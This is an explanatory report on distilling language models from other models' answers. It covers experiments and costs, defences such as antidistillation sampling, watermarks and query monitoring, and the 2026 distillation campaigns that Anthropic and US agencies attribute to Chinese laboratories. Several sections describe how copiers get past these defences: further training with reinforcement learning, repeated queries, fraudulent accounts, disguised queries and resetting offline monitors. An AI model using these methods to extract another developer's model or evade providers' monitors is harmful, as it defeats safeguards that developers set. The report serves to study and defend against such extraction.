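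Muennighoff and colleagues raised the score further, to 56.7%, by controlling how long the model reasoned. When the model tried to stop, their software added the word "Wait" to make it continue. The earlier rise to 50.0% does not depend on this method. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found a similar link between reasoning length and score in models whether or not they were trained by distillation, and found that the link comes mainly from cutting the reasoning short at the low end.

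### Why the results of 2023 and 2025 differ

The amount of data cannot explain the difference. Even at 10,000 tokens each, the 1,000 traces in the s1 experiment would total 10 million tokens, a fifteenth of the largest dataset from 2023.

The kind of data is a better explanation. A ChatGPT answer about who sang a song supplies one fact, which doesn't help with the next question. A reasoning trace shows a method, including checks and false starts, and much of that method carries over to other problems.

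The students were also stronger. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could already solve 84% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition questions, before training on Gemini's traces. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that its original training included so much reasoning that the new examples only activated an existing ability. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues similarly held that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge and fine-tuning helps bring it out. They found that a larger base model improved the copies much more than additional imitation data did.

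Finally, the studies differed in how closely the training matched the test. The disappointing results of 2023 came from training on general conversation and testing particular skills. The 2025 studies mostly trained and tested the same skills, as the successful Natural Questions experiment had. None of these experiments varied the data, the student and the test separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

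If fine-tuning mainly activates capabilities the student model already has, then how much a copier gains from a developer's answers depends on which public models the copier can train on them. The same 1,000 answers could help the owner of a strong model a great deal and be nearly useless to the owner of a weak one. A developer can't control how capable the available public models are, and obfuscating its own model doesn't change that.

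### How the student's capacity limits the result

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured how a student's performance depends on its size, its data and its teacher. They trained models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens. Their measure was the loss, the average cross-entropy between a model's predictions and the actual next token, so lower is better. They fitted the formula

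*L*ₛ = *L*ₜ + *G* × (*A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ)ᶜ.

*L*ₛ is the student's loss, *L*ₜ the teacher's, *N* the student's number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens it learns from. *A*, *B*, *a*, *b* and *c* are positive constants. As the student and its data grow without limit, the part in brackets shrinks to zero and the student's loss approaches the teacher's.

The factor *G* describes how hard the teacher is to imitate. It equals

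*G* = *L*ₜ⁻ᵖ × (1 + (*L*ₜ/(*d* *L*₀))¹ᐟᶠ)⁻ʳᶠ,

where *L*₀ is the loss the student would reach by ordinary training on the same amount of data, and *p*, *d*, *f* and *r* are further constants. A better teacher has a lower *L*ₜ, which makes *G* larger. The first term of the formula for *L*ₛ then falls while the second rises. At some point the second wins, and improving the teacher makes the student worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap.

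A copier with a small student may therefore do better with a mid-sized teacher than with the best model on the market. In some of the experiments a student beat its teacher, although the formula always puts the student's loss above the teacher's. Busbridge and colleagues trained their students from scratch on ordinary web text, using the teacher's full probabilities, so the formula does not directly predict what happens when someone fine-tunes a finished model on reasoning traces.

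They also worked out when distillation saves computation. If *F*(*N*) is the work a model of size *N* does to process one token, the total is roughly

3*F*(*N*ₛ)*D*ₛ + *F*(*N*ₜ)*D*ₛ + 3*F*(*N*ₜ)*D*ₜ,

for training the student, running the teacher and training the teacher. When one student has to bear all three costs, ordinary training always gives a better model for the same computation. Distillation comes out ahead only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and if the student's training is not too long. A copier meets the first condition automatically, because the developer has paid for the third term. The second term is part of the API price. Someone with an obfuscated copy would pay for it directly, multiplied by however much the obfuscation slows the model down.

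### Students that act as agents

Commercial models increasingly work as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a web browser. Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, distilled this skill from Gemini 3 Pro into a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters. Gemini explored six websites, invented 3,000 tasks and attempted them. It then judged its attempts using notes it had made, while inventing the tasks, about what success should look like. Lù and Reddy fine-tuned the Qwen model on the 2,322 successful attempts.

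They then tested the student on five sets of tasks, of which only WebArena uses the websites from the training data:

| Test | Before | After | Teacher | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 31.0% | 41.5% | 51.2% | 52% |
| VisualWebArena | 28.5% | 33.9% | 49.0% | 26% |
| WorkArena, simple office tasks | 33.3% | 51.5% | 79.7% | 39% |
| WorkArena++, longer office tasks | 2.2% | 9.7% | 41.6% | 19% |
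| MiniWoB, very short tasks | 63.2% | 69.0% | 74.7% | 50% |

The student's skill carried over to office software it had not been trained on, probably because filling in a form or filtering a list works similarly across applications. It still had difficulty with long tasks. It matched an undistilled Qwen model three times its size on WebArena, but scored only about half as high as that model on the longer office tasks.

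A better teacher model helped students more than additional data did. Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model, failed more often and took more steps before stopping, so it produced 22,707 training examples, compared with 16,353 from Gemini 3 Pro. Students trained on Flash's examples did substantially worse on WebArena than those trained on Pro's.

On-policy methods help with long tasks. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the student can consult a stronger model during training, which then uses that experience to score the student's own attempts. Without the stronger model's help at test time, the student succeeded in 59.8% of tasks across five domains. A student trained instead to imitate the responses it had produced with help succeeded in 55.4%. Students with 4 and 9 billion parameters also gained between 4 and 10 points on two separate tests, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro.

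Some skills can pass from teacher to student without any training. *D-Skill* (2026) turns records of a teacher's work into written instructions that the student reads before starting a task. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the teacher, a Qwen model's score on a spreadsheet test rose from 28.0 to 71.7, while the teacher scored 79.3. Across two agentic tests and several pairs of models, the instructions closed 83% to 95% of the gap between student and teacher. The students' weights did not change, so the students must already have been able to do the individual steps and lacked only the knowledge of how to combine them.

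A very small student may not be able to use what it is taught. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a web-searching student with 1.7 billion parameters, distilled from GPT-4.1. Where the teacher makes steady progress, the student gets stuck and repeats similar searches that don't work.

### How much depends on the reasoning trace

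Many providers hide their models' reasoning traces. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) compares students trained with and without reasoning traces on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A Qwen student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 74.9% after training on full traces and 6.1% after training on final answers alone. A Llama student with 3 billion parameters scored 57.7% and 5.2%, respectively. On a harder set of problems, the Qwen student scored 44.2% with traces and 10.4% without.

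This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of hiding a trace in a commercial product. A student trained only on final answers learns to state a number without working anything out, and small models do arithmetic poorly that way. A chatbot that hides its trace usually still explains the solution to a mathematics problem in its visible reply, though it leaves out the false starts and much of the checking. The web-agent experiment, whose examples averaged about 1,000 characters of reasoning per step, also found that the traces contributed to the student's gains, along with other parts of the method.

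Training a student model on explanations made up after the fact can harm its reasoning. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared reasoning written by a model that already knew the answer with reasoning written by one that didn't. Training on the first kind lowered the MATH-500 score by 16.2 points. Most of the damage came from examples that gave the answer early and then justified it instead of deriving it.

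However, *TraceForge* (2026) reports slightly better results when the teacher's original traces were replaced with traces from another source, in a style more familiar to the student, while the questions and answers stayed the same. Hiding the trace therefore makes a model's answers less useful for training, but how much less depends on the task and on what other material a copier has.

### What students lose

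A student can improve at the task it trains on and get worse at other tasks. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that fine-tuning models for specialised subjects lowered their general scores by 33.2 percentage points on average. Training on nutrition reduced how often one Qwen model acknowledged that a query was not about food, from 99.6% to 10.7% of the time. These results concern fine-tuning in general, which includes distillation on text.

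Fine-tuning on answers from another company's model can damage the skill it is meant to improve. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's reasoning score fell from 46.8% to 41.0% after fine-tuning on answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and attributes the drop to how different Gemini's text is from what Qwen would have written. Qwen3-8B had already been trained extensively, so it had more skill to lose than a raw base model.

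Distillation on a single subject doesn't always make the student forget other skills. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) distilled a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model into a 0.6-billion-parameter one using only mathematics, and the student's average score on general tests went up. On-policy training raised it most. The teacher and student came from the same family, though, and the student was a small base model with plenty of room to improve.

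Other losses don't appear in the usual scores. *Probing to Refine* (2026) notes that a distilled model may solve a problem such as 5 − 2 = 3 and still fail on its reverse, 3 + 2 = 5. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) warns that a student can match its teacher's accuracy but become less reliable in other ways, such as expressing the right level of confidence or declining to answer when it should. A customer choosing a medical assistant might care about these abilities as much as about exam results.

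Distillation can also carry over safety behavior. The 2023 models trained to imitate ChatGPT produced less toxic text than the models they started from, because they had learned to decline the kinds of request that ChatGPT declines. This matters to a developer whose main worry is misuse, although whoever owns the copy can train the behavior away.

### What the answers would cost

A rough calculation shows how cheap the teacher's side of distillation can be. Suppose a copier wants 800,000 samples, as in DeepSeek's experiment. Guo and colleagues report that R1 used an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens on a set of competition problems. If every sample were that long, the total would be

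800,000 × 8,793 ≈ 7.0 billion tokens.

API prices vary widely. At an assumed $10 to $50 per million output tokens, the 800,000 samples would cost about $70,000 to $350,000, and a set of 1,000, as in the s1 experiment, would cost about $90 to $440. If a frontier model costs $300 million to develop, in line with the *International AI Safety Report*'s estimate of hundreds of millions, the 800,000 samples would cost 0.02% to 0.12% of that.

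The sum leaves out a good deal:

- The student needs its own pretraining, which is by far the largest omission. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek built R1, learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, about 2,100 times as many as the 7 billion in the example. A copier who starts from a good open model gets this free. One who doesn't has to pay for it.
- Some answers are unusable. Lù and Reddy discarded nearly a quarter of their teacher's attempts.
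- Providers charge for input as well as output. An agent may have to send a description of the whole web page at every step, which can cost more than its replies.
- Somebody has to find good questions. Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59 for every one they used, and ran two other models on them to judge their difficulty.
- Training the student takes computing time, though often little. The s1 model needed about 7 hours of processor time, and the version trained on all 59,000 examples needed 394.
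- The copier also pays for staff, testing and experiments that fail.

When the provider hides the reasoning, the copier also pays for tokens it never receives.

The comparison is also uneven because the $300 million pays for a model that is good at almost everything, while the 800,000 samples improve an existing model in a few subjects. Covering a hundred fields with 800,000 samples each would cost between $7 million and $35 million, still well below the cost of a frontier model, but the student might not have the capacity to learn it all.

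### Why so few answers are enough

Recovering every weight of a trillion-weight model would take at least hundreds of millions of text answers, but training a student model on a thousand traces nearly doubled its score in competition mathematics. Nearly all of the student's ability must have come from its earlier training, because the traces are too small to contain much of it. At 10,000 tokens each and 17 bits per token, they hold at most 170 million bits, or about 21 megabytes. The student's 32 billion weights take up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits each, about 3,000 times as much.

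The student also has a much easier target than weight recovery does. Weight recovery has to find one particular function, including its behaviour on inputs that nobody cares about, whereas many different functions would score 50% on AIME and training only has to find one of them. The student can reach that score using different methods from its teacher's, and get different problems wrong.

A copy trained on so few answers is good mainly at the skills the questions drew on. The student that had never seen a 3 could still learn about it from the probabilities its teacher assigned when shown other digits, but a student that receives only text is much less likely to pick up a skill the questions didn't cover.

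## Attempts to make a model's answers harder to learn from

If a model's answers reveal too much, the developer can change them. Obfuscation must leave a program's function unchanged, but the developer can alter the function first and then obfuscate the altered version. However, customers pay for the same information that a copier trains on, so most changes that hurt copiers also hurt customers.

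### Returning less

The simplest change is to leave things out. A classifier can return a label without a score, which makes its weights far more expensive to recover and costs nothing to a customer who only wants the label. Many language model providers have restricted access to token probabilities because of the risk of extraction, as Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) note in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*

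Reasoning traces are more useful to a copier than final answers alone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, reports in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that companies typically obscure their models' full reasoning, and that several show a summary instead. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) tested how much protection a summary gives. They trained one 3-billion-parameter Llama student on a teacher's full traces and another on approximate traces rebuilt from summaries and final answers. Right after distillation, the student trained on rebuilt traces did worse. After they trained both students further with reinforcement learning, the gap on hard mathematics problems nearly disappeared, and both beat a student that had skipped distillation. Results were similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as the teachers.

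Distillation from a teacher's text widens the range of problems that the student can solve at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning then makes those successes reliable. The traces therefore only have to be good enough to produce the first occasional successes. Javaheri and colleagues tested only mathematics, and only students with up to 3 billion parameters, so summaries might give more protection in other subjects or against larger students.

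A provider could cut the summaries further or shorten the answers themselves, but a mathematician who asks for a proof needs every step, just as someone copying the model does. Javaheri and colleagues consider it more sensible to refuse whole subjects. Anthropic's safeguards stop Claude Fable 5 from answering cybersecurity queries, which reportedly foiled a rival's attempt to distil its skills in that field. The safeguards also deny those answers to honest security researchers.

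All these restrictions would still work in a program that customers run privately, because the developer could obfuscate the summariser and the filters together with the model.

### Distorting the scores

A provider that does return probabilities can falsify them. In the earlier soup example, the teacher gave "hot", "cold" and "salty" 70%, 20% and 10%, the student gave them 50%, 30% and 20%, and training moved the student towards the teacher. To reverse this, the provider can double the student's probabilities and subtract the teacher's, which gives 30%, 40% and 30%. Training on those numbers moves the student directly away from the teacher's probabilities.

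*QUEEN* (2024) uses this reversal to protect classifiers. The provider has to guess the student's probabilities, and an honest customer who receives the false numbers will think that "cold" is the most likely word. The method therefore distorts only answers to queries that it rates as sensitive, and limits how many of those it answers honestly. An obfuscated program could include the distortion, but the limit requires a count of past queries, which somebody running the program privately can reset by starting from a fresh copy.

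### Antidistillation sampling

If a model returns only text, the developer has no probabilities to falsify and has to change which tokens the model picks. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to do this in *Antidistillation Sampling*. The teacher should write text that it might plausibly have written anyway, but that makes a student trained on it worse at a chosen task. Since the developer doesn't know which model the copier will train, they use a small model, called the proxy, in its place.

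For each possible next token, let Δ be how much the proxy's loss on the task would rise if the proxy trained on that token. The method multiplies the token's usual probability by *e* to the power λΔ, where λ sets the strength of the defence, then rescales the results to add up to one. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% and factors of 0.5, 1 and 3, each product is 0.3, so after rescaling each token has a one-in-three chance.

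Working out Δ directly would take a separate training step for every token in the vocabulary, at every position in the text. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. Let θ be the proxy's weights and *g* the direction in which its loss on the task rises fastest. Moving the weights a tiny distance ε*g* gives a slightly worse proxy, and

Δ(token) ≈ [log *p*(token; θ + ε*g*) − log *p*(token; θ)] / ε.

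If a token becomes more likely as the proxy gets worse, training the proxy on that token also makes the proxy worse. Running each of the two versions of the proxy once gives Δ for every token in the vocabulary.

The researchers tested antidistillation sampling on a teacher with 7 billion parameters and a student from a different model family than the proxy. For comparison, they also raised the teacher's temperature, which made its text more random. By the time the random text left the student worse off than no distillation would have, the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%. With antidistillation sampling, the teacher was still 70% accurate when the student reached that point.

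Accuracy doesn't capture all the harm to customers. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that a defended teacher may reach the right answer through reasoning that is hard to follow, for example by switching to another language when the question was in English. This hurts customers who read the reasoning to check the answer, though not those who only want the answer.

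### Copiers who adapt

The student in those experiments trained on every trace exactly as it came. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, tested an adaptive student that gives more weight to the traces that help it most. They also proposed a cheaper defence, Product-of-Experts, which picks tokens in proportion to

*p*ₜ¹⁻ᵞ × *p*ₚᵞ,

where *p*ₜ is the teacher's probability, *p*ₚ the proxy's, and γ a number between 0 and 1. This holds the teacher back where it is much more confident than a weaker model. Suppose there are two options and the teacher gives the right one 90%, while the proxy gives it 50%. At γ = 0.65 the mixture gives it 68%.

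The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, and on the harder MATH set. The last column compares the time needed to generate the text with the time an undefended teacher needs.

| Test | Defence | Teacher | Ordinary student | Adaptive student | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
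| GSM8K | Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |
| MATH | None | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1× |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9× |
| MATH | Product-of-Experts | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3× |

Antidistillation sampling appears to lower the student model's GSM8K score by 23 points and the teacher's by only 5. With an adaptive student, both scores fall by about 5 points. The true tradeoff may be worse for the developer, because this student only reweighted the traces it already had and made no further queries.

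Libon and colleagues point out that a defence which makes the teacher wrong more often also makes honest customers ask again, so the provider has to allow repeated questions, and a copier can use the same allowance. The original evaluation of antidistillation sampling had allowed one query per question. When Libon and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, students trained under the larger allowance recovered nearly all the lost accuracy at the stronger settings. At the three mildest settings, twice as many queries as questions were almost enough to recover it. They argue that any claim about a defence should state what the copier can do.

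Further training also weakens antidistillation sampling. Javaheri and colleagues applied it at strengths that reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value. After reinforcement learning, students of the two milder versions had almost caught up with a student of the undefended teacher. The strongest version did lasting damage to its student, but only because the teacher had become very bad.

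Newer defences are meant to work even when a copier cleans up the data. Garbled passages are easy to spot and discard, so Hartman (2026, *Hiding in Plain Sight*) required the defence's changes to be hard to detect. The method impaired students of several sizes and families while preserving the teacher's accuracy. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) instead mixes different writing styles into the traces, and students still did worse on GSM8K after a paraphrasing program had rewritten the text. That program was an older one, though, so the result is little evidence that the defence would work against a copier with a modern language model and the computing power for reinforcement learning.

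A developer could build any of these sampling rules into an obfuscated program, with the proxy hidden inside, but the rules are better suited to an API. Someone who holds the program can repeat questions without paying a fee, and the extra generation time multiplies any slowdown from the obfuscation. Once somebody finds a way around the defence, the developer cannot change the copies already in use.

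### Marks that a student inherits

A developer that can't prevent copying may still be able to prove it happened. A text watermark uses a secret key to favour some tokens over others. In a common design, the key and the last few tokens divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list at each step, and the software picks green tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. A student trained on enough of this text learns the same preference, and researchers call a watermark that carries over in this way "radioactive".

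To test a suspected copy, the developer feeds it watermarked text one token at a time and records which token it predicts next. Suppose the watermark favors half the vocabulary, called the green tokens, at each step. Over 10,000 predictions, a model that wasn't trained on watermarked text should choose about 5,000 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 50. The probability of it choosing 5,300 or more, six standard deviations above the average, is about one in a billion. *TextSeal* (2026) found that all three watermarks it tested passed to a student model with 3 billion parameters strongly enough for this kind of test to detect them.

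The calculation is correct only if an innocent model would choose green tokens half the time. A model may repeat a phrase from the text in front of it, and if the phrase is green, the repetition looks like evidence of copying. *TextSeal* therefore scores each short sequence of tokens only the first time it appears. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes a subtler error that arises when the watermarking software generates several whole passages and keeps the greenest. The software tends to keep passages where green words were natural choices anyway, so an innocent model that writes in a similar way will predict green tokens more than half the time.

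Other marks need less data or less access. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* plants an arbitrary association in the teacher's traces, such as "x137 = 666", then checks whether the student has learned it. Five queries were enough to detect the mark in all but one combination of student and mark. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) marks students that never receive the teacher's text. The teacher only scores their attempts, but its scores favour particular ways of solving and presenting a problem, which the students adopt. The mark remained detectable after continued training, but attempts to remove it weakened it.

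According to *Watermark Basins* (2026), a positive test establishes that the suspect model was trained on text marked with the developer's key, while a negative test applies only to the subject tested. Neither result shows how marked text got into the training data. Several of the 2023 copies of ChatGPT learned from conversations that users had posted online, and a watermark would have shown up in those copies too. The developer also has to query the suspect model, so the test can't be run on a copy that its owner keeps private.

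Watermarks harm honest customers much less than antidistillation does, since they need not make the answers worse. But a user who has the weights can easily leave them out. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka notes that Claude's text watermark is an inference-time technique that needs no retraining, which means the software adds it while picking tokens. An obfuscated program could include that step, provided the obfuscator hides the key. The developer could give each customer's copy its own key, which would act as a serial number. Obfuscation would not erase it, because the key affects the answers.

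However, testing would be harder for the developer of an offline program. *TextSeal*'s test feeds the student the traces it trained on. An API provider can find those traces in its logs, but the offline developer never sees them and would have to guess what the copier asked.

### Watching for copiers

Some methods leave the answers unchanged but treat users differently depending on their queries. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) proposes requiring each user's computer to solve a puzzle before it can read an answer. The puzzles get harder as the user extracts more information, so ordinary users wait only a little. A program running offline could also require puzzles, but without a reliable record of past queries it would have to set the same difficulty for everyone.

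More often, the provider looks for suspicious queries and blocks the accounts that send them. This is difficult because copiers ask reasonable questions. Anthropic describes a prompt asking for expert data analysis that looks harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Javaheri and colleagues think examining queries in batches is the most promising defence, but found no public evidence that any provider does it in time to stop a copying campaign.

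False alarms limit how strict a monitor can be. Suppose 100 of a provider's million customers are copying its model, and a monitor flags 99% of them and 1% of everyone else. It will flag 99 copiers and about 10,000 honest customers. *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda) derives upper limits on detection for a related problem, in which attackers send many similar queries to find an input that fools a classifier.

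### Queries that cannot be told from innocent ones

For some functions, no efficient monitor can recognise a copier from the queries. This follows from *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021), which examines whether someone can learn a function through queries while an observer who sees every query and answer learns nothing useful. Its definition requires a simulator that has only random examples of the function but can imitate the whole exchange so well that no efficient test can distinguish the imitation from the real one.

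Their simplest case is a parity function, which has a secret set of positions and outputs 1 if an odd number of the input's bits in those positions are 1. Suppose the inputs have six bits and the secret positions are the first and third. A learner wants the output for 100000, which shows whether the first position is in the set. Asking directly would give the plan away, so the learner disguises the query:

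1. The learner requests the outputs for some random inputs. Two of these are 011010 and 110011, and both give 1.
2. Adding the two inputs bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, gives 101001. The learner flips a random bit, here the fifth, to get the mask 101011.
3. Adding the mask to 100000 gives 001011. The learner sends this, and the answer is 1.
4. Parity functions turn sums of inputs into sums of outputs. The two random inputs contributed 1 + 1 = 0 to the answer, so the output for 100000 must be 1.

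The result would have been wrong if the flipped bit had been in a secret position, so the learner repeats the process with new masks and takes the majority answer. An observer doesn't know which examples went into the mask or which bits the learner flipped. With long inputs, distinguishing these queries from random strings would mean solving a version of Learning Parity with Noise, the problem of finding a secret parity function from random examples when some of the answers are wrong. Cryptographers widely believe this problem is hard.

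If an efficient monitor let through customers who send random inputs but caught this learner, it could be used to tell masked queries from random ones efficiently. The assumption rules that out, so an efficient monitor must either let both kinds of customer through or turn both away. Under a stronger version of the same assumption, Canetti and Karchmer extended covert learning to polynomial-size decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions about the input. They point out that such learners get around defences based on monitoring queries.

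These functions differ greatly from language models. Adding two parity inputs has a predictable effect on the output, which has no equivalent for English sentences. The argument also requires honest customers' inputs to look random, but a chatbot's customers write sentences, so random characters would stand out. The theorem does not cover what a provider knows apart from the queries and answers, such as payment details or links between accounts.

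A language model provider is also worse off than the theorem suggests because distillation works with ordinary questions. Covert learning is only interesting for functions that are hard to learn from random examples, since otherwise the learner has nothing to disguise. If a copier sends the kind of mathematics problems that students and engineers send every day, the provider can detect the copying only from the number of queries and the connections between accounts. Providers have caught some campaigns that way.

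The developer of a program that runs offline has neither kind of evidence. The developer could build in a monitor that makes the program refuse to answer after a suspicious series of queries, but the holder could restart the program from a saved copy that has no record of those queries.

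## Distillation campaigns reported against deployed frontier models

Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, says that AI laboratories in China have had more than 200 million unauthorised exchanges (each a query and its answer) with Claude, about 90% of them between May and July 2026. OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns against their models, and three US government agencies published a joint advisory on the subject in September 2026. These reports show what competitors do when they can query a frontier model but cannot get its weights. However, most of the evidence comes from the accusers, and nobody has published a measurement of how much the copying helped.

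### From 16 million exchanges to 190 million

OpenAI has complained about distillation since early 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic said that Chinese companies were harvesting their models' answers. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, called Anthropic's account the most detailed of the three in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026).

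Anthropic accused three companies of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, which targeted coding and tool use, and over 3.4 million to Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, which also targeted data analysis, computer vision and computer use. It attributed about 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used some of these to have Claude grade answers, which can provide the reward in reinforcement learning, and others to get censor-friendly replies to politically sensitive questions.

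In June, Anthropic wrote to two US senators accusing Alibaba of a distillation campaign, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that the campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June and produced 28.8 million exchanges.

The numbers grew again in September, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories and gave counts for five of them. The last column divides each count by the length of the period it covers.

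| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai outside China) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The other two were SenseTime and MiniMax. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax set up a company that resold access to American models. Anthropic believes MiniMax did this to collect the customers' conversations.

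The two figures for Alibaba overlap in time, so they cannot be added. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came after 5 June, at an average of about 2.2 million a day. This is plausible because Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million a day. But Anthropic may have traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after it wrote the letter.

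### What the copiers chose to take

Experiments show that a student model can learn a great deal from a teacher's answers, and the campaigns suggest that competitors find those answers valuable. If Anthropic's account is right, companies that already train strong models collected Claude's answers for months without having any of its weights.

The copiers mostly targeted coding, tool use, reasoning and multi-step tasks, which have been especially hard for student models to learn in experiments. They also wanted the best teacher model. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

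Reasoning traces were a main target. Anthropic reports that Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu all obtained some of Claude's reasoning. Two months earlier, *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) had stated that there was no evidence of copiers getting full non-public reasoning. If Anthropic is right, that is no longer true. The copiers got the reasoning through Claude's answers, so obfuscating the model would not have stopped them.

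Anthropic saw no attempts to copy its Mythos models, which it does not offer to the general public. Zhipu gave up trying to copy Claude Fable's cybersecurity skills because of the model's safeguards. It then turned to another American company's top model for help with cybersecurity and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 to grade the results.

Many of the exchanges served purposes other than directly producing training examples. Over ten days in June, Zhipu had more than 3 million exchanges with Claude and used most of them to clean up text it had already collected. Alibaba also had Claude help with its research and build software for training models. DeepSeek and Moonshot passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its replies as their own. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period.

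Relaying requests gave the two companies a supply of realistic questions, which are often harder to get than answers. It also exposed their customers' data. Anthropic found working login details for a Russian government database among the requests that DeepSeek passed on.

Anthropic says that the services the copiers used to reach Claude opened accounts with fake or stolen payment cards, and the NSA, CISA and FBI say that companies saved money by sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers. When queries cost so little, it can make sense to collect answers that are only slightly useful, so the volume of queries doesn't show how much the copiers would have paid for the answers.

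### The joint advisory and its dates

The NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun in their advisory of 8 September 2026. All except StepFun are also on Anthropic's list. The agencies said that the six companies had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They recommended that providers share information, look for suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers.

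The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. DeepSeek is the most prominent example because its R1 model surprised the industry by performing so well at a low reported cost. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of data obtained by distillation.

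The agencies' account of DeepSeek cannot be right as written. They say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 the company distilled a list of American models to train R1 and V3, the model that R1 builds on. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and most of the listed models came out later: Claude 3.7 in February 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 in May, Grok 4 in July, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. None of these could have helped train the original R1, and the last two came out after the period the agencies give.

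DeepSeek released updated versions of both models during 2025, so the agencies may have combined the sources for several versions into one list. The list also includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are old enough to have contributed to the original versions. But most of the list is not evidence of how much R1 relied on American models in January 2025.

The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that Fable 5 probably came out too late to have affected Kimi K3. The agencies' list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had released for anyone to download, so learning from that model did not require access to anything restricted.

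These problems weaken the advisory as evidence about particular models, but they don't show that the campaigns never happened. Toner, who is sceptical that distillation explains most of China's progress, still sees "strong evidence" that Chinese companies use it to extract capabilities from American models.

### Who is making the accusations

Anthropic identified the companies from IP addresses, information attached to the requests, and the infrastructure behind the accounts. Sometimes other American companies had seen the same activity. In Moonshot's case, details in the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. This evidence could be very strong, but outsiders cannot examine it. The advisory may not be fully independent support, because the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' own records.

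Anthropic also benefits if people believe the accusations. The companies it names compete with it, often at much lower prices. It supports American restrictions on the export of advanced chips, and the February post presents distillation as another reason for them. But the September report reveals that copiers repeatedly got past Anthropic's defences, which a company would not normally want to make public.

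Outsiders can see some of the evidence. Chinese models sometimes generate text identifying themselves as Claude, which Lambert attributes to training on Claude's text. This supports the claim that the developers used such text, but gives little indication of how much they used or how they got it.

The US government's interests are political as well as technical. The advisory appeared a few weeks before planned talks between Presidents Trump and Xi. Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, reports that Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, credited the country's AI development to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". The ministry told the United States to stop making unfounded accusations.

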